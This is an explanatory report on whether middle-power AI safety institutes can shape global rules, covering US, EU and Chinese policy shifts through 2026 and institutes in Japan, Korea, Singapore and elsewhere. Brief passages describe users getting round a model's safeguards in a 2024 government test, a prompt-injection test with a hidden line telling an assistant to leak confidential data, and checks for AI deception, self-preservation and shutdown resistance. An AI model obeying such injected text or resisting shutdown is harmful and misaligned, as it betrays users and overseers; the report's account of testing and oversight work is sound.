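# Can middle-power AI safety institutes shape global rules when the largest AI jurisdictions relax their own?

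## What are AI safety institutes, and what would count as shaping global rules?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, and governments from Canada to Kenya have since founded or announced their own. The companies that build the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese, so an institute in Ottawa, Tokyo or Singapore examines products made by firms over which its own government has little power. Whether these institutes and their governments can still influence the rules those firms follow depends partly on what the institutes are for and partly on what counts as influence.

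The models at issue are general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made this a legal term for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train these models.

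The phrase "at the time" poses some difficulty for lawmakers because the most advanced models keep changing. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, kept the definition relative, referring to models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day. Legislators tend to prefer a fixed number. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models cross it.

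Much of what governments have written about these models is soft law, meaning guidance, codes and declarations that carry no legal penalty. Firms can still feel pressure to follow it. A Japanese expert told Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a licensed bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI puts its licence at risk. In both cases the pressure comes from the firm's ongoing relationship with the body that issues the guidance, and a frontier developer in San Francisco has a much weaker relationship with a ministry in Tokyo.

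### What testing a model involves

An evaluator first decides what the test should find out, such as whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and chooses or builds tasks that address that question. The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator adjusts the prompts, settings and software around the model until it performs as well as it can. Without this step, a low score may only reflect a poorly set up test. The evaluator then runs the tasks, keeps logs, checks transcripts for faults in the test, estimates the uncertainty and reports the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The institutes broadly agree on these principles, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 summary from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They also agree that a test in one language may miss failures in another.

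*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, lists the institutes' tasks as including automated tests of ability, red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour), "human uplift" studies of how much a model adds to what a person can already do, and tests of agents that act somewhat independently. In November 2024, in an early case of pre-deployment testing (testing before release), the British and American institutes jointly examined the biological, cyber and software skills of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that users could get round its safeguards and obtain answers it should have withheld. This finding covers one model in one configuration. The British institute does not certify any system as safe, and critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, point out that small changes to a product built on a model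 can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result may not apply even to the next version.

### From Bletchley to a network without "safety" in its name

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise it access to their models before release, though no statute backed the promise. Britain and the United States launched their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Japan's institute and the EU's AI Office, which includes a safety unit, followed in early 2024. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* recounts that South Korea and Singapore presented their institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, while Australia, France and Kenya announced similar plans. Canada's institute opened in November 2024.

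At Seoul the governments also signed a Statement of Intent, in which they pledged to support such institutes and foster networks among them. The text describes an institute's work as research, testing "and/or" guidance on AI safety, so a body that only writes guidance would qualify.

Some accounts date the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the Seoul summit, and others to its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, its members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, here "the Network"), and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

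That explanation leaves out the politics. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Network may have changed its name to keep the United States as a member, but that is a guess. The United States did stay, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a notice from the American standards agency, presents the members' agreed practices under the new name.

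In July 2026 the Network had ten members, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which is home to frontier developers along with the United States, is not a member. Germany is not a member either, and its National Security Council decided only on 8 June 2026 to create an institute. Joint statements with Britain and France suggest that the German government intends the institute to take part in the Network's work, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

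### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They variously define it by a state's military and economic weight, its regional influence, its behaviour in international organisations, or how its diplomats describe it. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The analyst Anton Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. His definition excludes Kenya, which belongs to the Network and has a demanding AI bill before its parliament.

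Schwab and colleagues define AI middle powers by position instead of wealth. In their definition, a middle power hosts no frontier developer but has some say, as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks, over how companies deploy models and what they must show about them. The twenty jurisdictions in their study differ widely in national weight, with composite scores from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. But none of them can intervene during training, when a company fixes what a model can do. That shared limit seems the right basis for grouping them when asking who shapes the rules, and this report uses "middle power" in that sense from here on.

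France and Canada are borderline cases under this definition. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues count both countries as middle powers because, on outside estimates, neither company had trained a model above California's 10²⁶ threshold by 30 July 2026. The test is coarse because computing power is only an input, and an efficient developer could come close to the frontier while staying under the threshold. A single training run above the threshold in France would also move the country, and arguably the EU, out of the category.

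Britain is a more unusual case. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, and Schwab and colleagues include Britain in their sample. The British institute, though, has had early access to frontier models since it began, and its funding is about eight times the $10 million a year that Congress gives the American centre. Its achievements are a useful yardstick for the other institutes, but they are not a sound basis for predicting what those institutes will achieve.

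The European Union isn't a state, but it sets the binding rules on general-purpose models for France and Germany. It belongs with the middle powers because it has no frontier developer. However, it also has a very large market and a law that places duties directly on the companies that build the models, and no other middle power has both on a similar scale. The EU's success would therefore be weak evidence of what Australia or Kenya could do alone.

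### Measuring, compelling and writing standards

In the United States, one agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that manufacturers have to meet. In AI, these jobs mostly belong to different bodies, and people who expect an institute to "regulate AI" are usually treating them as a single job.

An AI safety institute tests what a model can do and how its safeguards fail, assesses how far the results can be trusted, and reports its findings. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its goal as making sure that governments are well placed to "understand and act on the risks" of advanced AI, which leaves the action to governments.

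A regulator can compel developers to act. The EU's AI Office, for example, can demand information from a developer, run its own evaluation, require changes to a model, restrict its sale, order it off the market and impose fines. Schwab and colleagues found bodies with an evaluation mandate in eleven jurisdictions, but only the AI Office had the power to act on the results.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards, which are agreed descriptions of how to run a test or manage a risk. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to them. In the EU, for example, standards can gain legal force through the AI Act, because a company that meets an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act. As of mid-2026, no harmonised standard existed for general-purpose models, so companies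 could not yet use this route for them.

Safety institutes are easy to confuse with regulators and standards bodies because several organisations have features of more than one. The AI Office both evaluates and enforces. The American centre has "standards" in its name and sits under the national standards agency, but it does not regulate developers. Germany's institute is starting with capacity from two regulators, the national cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, but the government says it will have no regulatory tasks. Digital Watch notes complaints that institutes duplicate the work of ISO. The policy researcher Fort, cited by Kore and Dhawan, instead sees an opportunity for institutes in standards work, because their technical staff and government backing help when countries negotiate a standard.

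One argument for separating measurement from enforcement is that a company is probably more willing to hand over an unreleased model if the people examining it can't fine it. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups in Germany want the new institute to be clearly separate from the regulators so that frontier developers will cooperate with it on trust. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can also stop, and an institute with no powers depends on others to act on what it learns. If its country has no frontier developer, it may well depend on a foreign government.

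### Four tests of influence

"Shaping global rules" can mean anything from writing a manual that others download to changing American law. The claim is easier to assess when broken into four outcomes, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Other institutes, companies or independent evaluators use an institute's methods.
2. Other states copy a rule into their own law or guidance.
3. Frontier developers change their conduct worldwide, including in places where no law requires it.
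4. A great power, meaning the United States or China, changes its own rules.

The order roughly follows how much the other side has to give up. An evaluator gives up almost nothing by adopting a free testing tool, whereas a great power that tightens the rules for its own leading companies may believe it is giving its rival an advantage. The steps don't have to happen in sequence, though. A developer might change its behaviour everywhere because of one large market, even if no other state has copied that market's law.

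Borrowed methods are the easiest outcome to document and to overstate. If a laboratory in another country runs a test that Singapore designed, people learn more about the model, but the developer need not do anything differently. Some observers expect more to follow, a view that Schwab and colleagues call "convergence through practice". On this view, voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments, then common standards, and finally market expectations that work much like regulation. This is a forecast of how methods might come to change conduct, and each step needs its own evidence.

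A resemblance between two laws is weak evidence that one influenced the other unless the drafting record, the wording or the people involved connect them. South Korea's AI law, like the EU's, uses a computing threshold to identify the most powerful models. But Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and makes it one of three conditions that must all be met. Korean drafters may have borrowed the idea from the EU, or drafters in both places may have drawn on a wider discussion at the time.

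Influence on developers counts when it changes the model or how the company builds and releases it. A firm that prepares fuller paperwork for European customers but sells the identical model elsewhere with less has changed little besides its documents. Timing also matters, because if a developer was already running a test before a government asked for it, the government may have only written down existing practice, in which case the company shaped the rule.

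A change in a great power's own rules would be the most impressive result, but also the hardest to trace to foreign influence, since the US and China have many domestic reasons for what they do. California is harder to classify. It is neither a great power nor a middle power, but several frontier developers have their headquarters there, and it can regulate them at home as no foreign government can. If California adopted a duty from a foreign code, that would count for more than adoption by a country with no frontier developer, but less than a change in US federal law.

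Kore and Dhawan suggest other measures of an institute's success, including public trust and contributions to science. These are fair ways to judge whether an institute is worth its budget, but an institute could do well on both even if the companies it tests changed nothing.

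## Have the largest AI jurisdictions really relaxed their safety requirements?

It is only partly true that the largest AI jurisdictions have relaxed their safety requirements. The United States revoked its one federal reporting duty for frontier developers in January 2025, and the European Union has postponed many duties that fall mostly on companies other than frontier developers. China has kept adding requirements. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating binding duties, which a government can enforce with penalties, with voluntary testing, which a company can abandon. The US government now imposes fewer binding duties than in 2024 but tests models from more companies, so people who look only at duties reach the opposite conclusion from people who look only at testing.

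### What the United States revoked

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a very large model and to share the results of their own safety tests. The size threshold corresponded to roughly a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Companies did not need permission to train or release anything, and the Commerce Department never finalized a rule, proposed in September 2024, that would have required the reports quarterly.

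President Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, as Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) recounts. The revocation ended the government's legal right to know who was training the largest models and what their tests had found. That loss matters because officials can't ask questions about a model they have never heard of. But the duty on developers was only to share information, and no federal law had ever required a frontier developer to take a safety test before release, let alone pass one.

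Government testing relied on agreements instead. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the federal institute access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency. But they remained in place after the Biden order ended, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. More companies have therefore promised the US government access to their models under Trump than under Biden.

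Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose binding duties on frontier safety, the best known being California's SB 53. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026. It found that the states' most demanding proposals failed, and that the ones that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did.

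The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws. A first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so frontier developers in the United States still have binding safety duties to state governments until a court or Congress overrides those laws.

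### The thirty-day review

The White House's attitude toward AI safety changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Until then, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), administration officials had dismissed national-security worries about AI and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. By early May they were discussing whether to make government vetting of AI models mandatory. The White House's cyber office was also drafting a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before any level of government used them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

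Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump cancelled the release of one version of an executive order in late May, then signed a narrower one on 2 June that does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow product releases.

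Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

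The review is weaker than "30 days of government testing before release" suggests. Thirty days is the maximum, and the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does or only just before. The order also expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence or permit. It covers only hacking, whereas the joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 also covered biological skills. Testing those skills now depends on the Commerce Department's separate agreements.

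Even within those limits, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risk, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already hold security clearances and don't depend on the developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decisions.

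The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. As of 10 September, it had not published the framework and had no plans to, according to CBS News (2026). Even the companies that took part were working largely from memory, sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). They also said the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their unreleased models cause. A recent breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had made that omission embarrassing.

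Secrecy also limits what other countries can adopt. A foreign institute can reuse a published test, and a foreign legislature can copy a published threshold, but neither can do much with a classified benchmark. Keeping some of it classified is reasonable because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but that reason does not obviously extend to the rules on who takes part and what they must report.

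### The September pact and the institute's new masters

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest American technology companies and announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories promised internal controls to keep their models behaving as intended. They also agreed to work with outside auditors, whose checks would include whether models break into other systems. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and the companies can apparently pick their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the promises.

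The pact may still have some legal effect. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that publicly promises an audit and skips it could face questions about whether it misled people, but this does not amount to a duty to make a model safe.

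Trump signed an order on the same occasion telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The "SI" in CAISSI, the federal institute's new abbreviation, presumably stands for that term. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

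CAISI hired a director in April, and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency has been filling in. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies whose systems it tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

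Control of the center appears to be moving to the White House. In October a White House official told the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would transfer there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, adds that the official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe a shift of control to the White House.

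Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and a larger budget. Both could happen. For people outside the American government, the end of publication probably matters more than who the staff answer to, because without the reports they can't tell whether the White House has interfered.

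### What Congress might still do

The leading AI bill in Congress would both override state laws and impose federal safety duties. It began in June 2026 as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. In exchange, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

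Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". Trahan's office replied that audits, transparency and whistleblower protections work better as federal standards, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws.

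In July the sponsors introduced a more demanding version, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with the size of the company, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit.
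- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also have to hire a government-licensed verification body with access to unredacted records at any time.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, and companies that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. Private verifiers would do the routine checking, so the bill would not make government testing compulsory. It would also stop states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and this time the summary gives no three-year limit. Companies would face one federal law with considerably stronger powers instead of several state laws.

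LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July and that it was still there in early September. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), published later that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

The elections then went heavily to the Democrats. WilmerHale counts 256 House seats for them against 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats against 44. Candidates of both parties had raised worries about AI during the campaign. The firm expects the new majorities to question officials about CAISSI's capacity and independence, which they can do without anyone's consent. Passing a law is harder, because it must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity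 for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to join them.

The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the elections had not changed any federal duty by early December. Any bill that has not passed by the time it sits will lapse. The elections have made hearings almost certain and a compromise like the FRONTIER Act more likely, although the Democrats now have less reason to give up state laws in return for it.

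### China has kept adding rules

China regulates AI mainly as a service offered to the public, and it never had an equivalent of the Biden order to revoke. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it launches a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

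For this assessment, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document of February 2024, requires developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The second threshold stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. A revised version of the document became a national standard in November 2025.

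Since September 2025, China has required companies to attach visible labels to AI-generated content that might mislead people and to embed hidden labels in the files. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. It includes the law's first provision on AI, which commits the state to monitoring and assessing the risks of AI, and it raises fines for security violations generally. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

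China has shown signs of restraint. The final 2023 measures were milder than the draft and exempted research that a company does not offer to the public. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. But existing duties stayed in place and the government added new ones, so China does not fit the American pattern of revoking a duty and then inviting companies to volunteer.

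China's rules are binding and include compulsory checks before launch, but they do not make it the strict jurisdiction that the United States used to be. Most of the 31 risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, so a model could satisfy the assessment and still help someone build a weapon. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is soft law. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public inside China, so they do not cover a Chinese developer that serves only foreign users. Chinese rules therefore give a user in Nairobi or Jakarta very little protection.

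### What the European Union postponed

The EU did delay a major part of its AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. These rules require providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives both dates and notes that the same law banned apps that produce fake nude images.

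Sixteen months is a long delay for someone rejected by an unchecked hiring system. Officials justified it by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Critics saw it as a concession to industry. They have a point, because the legislature could postpone the deadline again, and companies that prepared early have paid for work their competitors could put off.

But the high-risk duties apply to particular uses of AI and mostly fall on companies other than frontier developers. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Models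 already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk rules had been due to start. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law therefore became stricter for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, when the EU was supposedly relaxing its rules.

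### Deregulation or a turn toward national security?

The case for calling these changes deregulation is strongest in Washington. The federal government replaced an enforceable duty with invitations. Trump's June order begins with his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it rules out licensing. His administration has tried to remove the state laws that still bind developers, and it has left its own testing center with little money, no permanent director and no public output. The EU, too, postponed duties it had spent years negotiating. On this reading, voluntary testing mostly protects companies from stricter rules, and the companies' remarks to Axios in May lend that view some support.

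Some evidence supports the view that the US is turning toward national security. The NSA now decides which models matter, the director of national intelligence coordinates AI policy, and three more developers have agreed to tests. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from safety, meaning building human values into AI, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. This is the most direct federal intervention so far, and it is inconsistent with a government simply withdrawing from AI oversight.

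Security and safety can also conflict, because officials who worry about how an enemy could use a model may have little objection to how their own side uses it. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to keep the military from using its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House rejected any such limits and banned Claude from military use.

The security reading seems to explain more of what has happened since April 2026, including the secrecy and the focus on hacking. It doesn't explain why participation is voluntary, which still reflects the older preference for deregulation. The United States dropped its reporting requirement, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules. But the United States never had a general federal duty to submit frontier models for testing before release, and China never had a binding test for catastrophic misuse. Government testing has grown by agreement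 in the United States and by law in China, while the EU has gained the power to demand it.

This is a less familiar problem for a middle power than a simple loosening of rules. The American government may know more about the most dangerous models than it did in 2024, but it publishes less of what it knows. It can also restrict a model abruptly without first setting a standard that another country could adopt.

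## What can the institutes outside the United States and Britain do?

The American government now publishes little of what it learns about frontier models, which gives other governments more reason to test models themselves. More than half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that could run such tests. These bodies can examine any model already on the market, write testing methods and advise ministers. Few can reliably get access to a model before its release, and only the EU's AI Office can make a developer act on a bad result.

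### Eight bodies in nine jurisdictions

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and its secretariat is inside the IPA, a state technology agency, according to an overview by J-AISI (2026). The institute advises the government on tests and standards, gathers knowledge from Japanese companies and universities, and works with foreign institutes. It had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Three months earlier, the government had planned to double that number "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

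According to the status report, AI specialists are scarce, and civil-service rules limit what the institute can offer them. The report adds that the institute's partner organisations handle information under different policies, which makes it hard to respond quickly. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, also holds a senior post at the insurance group Sompo.

South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The institute began in late 2024 with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim told the paper that the institute was not a regulator and would not get in the way of Korean AI companies expanding abroad. When it opened, 24 companies, universities and research institutes agreed to work with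 it, as Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported. Its three sections cover policy (including national security risks), evaluation and basic research, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page.

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, on testing models, designing them safely, checking AI-generated content, and policy. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* puts public investment in the centre at S$50 million. That sum predates the institute and covers all the centre's research on digital trust, so it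 is a poor guide to how much Singapore spends on testing models.

Canada has renamed its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, a name that closely follows the Network's. It has promised in its 2026 AI strategy to expand the institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research programmes while another does research directed by the government. The national research council has been advertising for people to evaluate frontier models. The expert expected no general AI law, because the government's priority is to turn research into products.

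Australia, France and India have institutes too, but the most concrete work in Australia and India comes from other parts of government. The Australian state of New South Wales makes its agencies assess the AI systems they use. The assessment includes questions about whether staff can shut a system down without resistance and whether the system shows signs of deception or self-preservation. India's 2025 guidelines would require human approval before an AI system takes a critical action. Both the assessment and the guidelines address the people who use AI, and neither gives the national institute any power over the company that built the model.

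The European Commission's AI Office has about 60 staff by J-AISI's count. It has hired METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, to help it assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The Commission has also promised to fund more testing capacity by 2027. Researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues think the office has too few resources for its mandate, and that developers may end up leading the implementation of the Code of Practice.

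Kenya belongs to the Network, but Schwab and colleagues list no Kenyan evaluation body. Kenya's national AI strategy promises a channel for reporting serious incidents, which does not exist yet. A bill before its parliament would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, which Japan and Singapore have not given their institutes. But critics cited by Kore and Dhawan say that members from poorer countries risk becoming token participants if they lack money and technical staff.

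| Jurisdiction | Body and parent | Founded | Staff and budget | Power to compel developers | Example of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | J-AISI, secretariat in the IPA | February 2024 | About 30 staff | None | Free, open-source testing tool |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, within ETRI | Late 2024 | 8 staff at first, about 30 planned | None | Tests of 42 released models |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at NTU, with IMDA | Designated May 2024 | S$50 million for the whole centre | None | Published reports on the Network's joint tests |
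| Canada | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | November 2024 | — | None | Academic research programmes |
| Australia | National AI safety institute | Announced November 2025 | — | None | — |
| France | National evaluation institute | Plans announced May 2024 | — | None | — |
| India | National AI safety institute | — | — | None | — |
| European Union | AI Office, within the European Commission | Early 2024 | About 60 staff | Information requests, evaluations, fines | Contract with METR on loss-of-control risk |
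| Kenya | Member of the Network, no listed evaluation body | — | — | None until its AI bill passes | — |

The lower half of the table has gaps because Schwab and colleagues, the main source for those rows, recorded each body's formal powers but did not collect budgets or staff numbers. A dash therefore does not mean that a government keeps the figure secret.

### From a testing guide to a test

J-AISI has written two main guides for companies that build or sell AI systems, one on what to check and the other on red-teaming. It revised both in March 2025, adding checks for systems that handle images and sound as well as text. It also attached detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype.

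Suppose a company wants to test a customer-service chatbot. It starts by using the evaluation guide to decide which failures matter. J-AISI's definition of AI safety covers harm to people, unfair treatment, misuse of personal data, weak security, and systems that outsiders cannot verify. The company then turns each concern into specific test items, such as a request for another customer's address, and collects prompts to test for each one. Next, a red team tries to break the system, and it can draw on J-AISI's published catalogue of known attacks. The company records what went wrong, fixes it and tests again.

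Many companies got stuck on the second step, turning general advice into test items and data, which J-AISI found takes specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. In September 2025 it therefore released a free tool with test data and open source code, which companies can adapt to their own products. About ten companies joined a task force the following month to say where the tool did and didn't fit their business.

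This work is useful, but it mostly concerns products that Japanese companies build, often on top of someone else's model. The companies test the products themselves and decide what to do about the results. J-AISI says it will start to build independent evaluation of AI, including the misuse of frontier models. So as of March 2026, its published methods were much more developed than its own ability to test the most capable models.

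Singapore has taken a similar route with AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and toolkit. Schwab and colleagues note that it is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. Singapore's testing documents cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside material that an AI system will read. To test for it, an evaluator might ask an assistant to summarise a document containing a hidden line that tells it to reveal confidential data, and see whether it does. The documents also cover small changes to an input designed to cause mistakes, and tampering with the data a system relies on.

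None of these Singaporean documents is binding. The only firm commitment is the government's promise, in its 2023 AI strategy, to test frontier models itself.

The South Korean institute tests finished models directly. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them already public and some of them for hacking ability, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The institute has published its results for Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The science ministry told Money Today that such publication is very rare. The ministry counted two joint British and American projects, and none by Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia.

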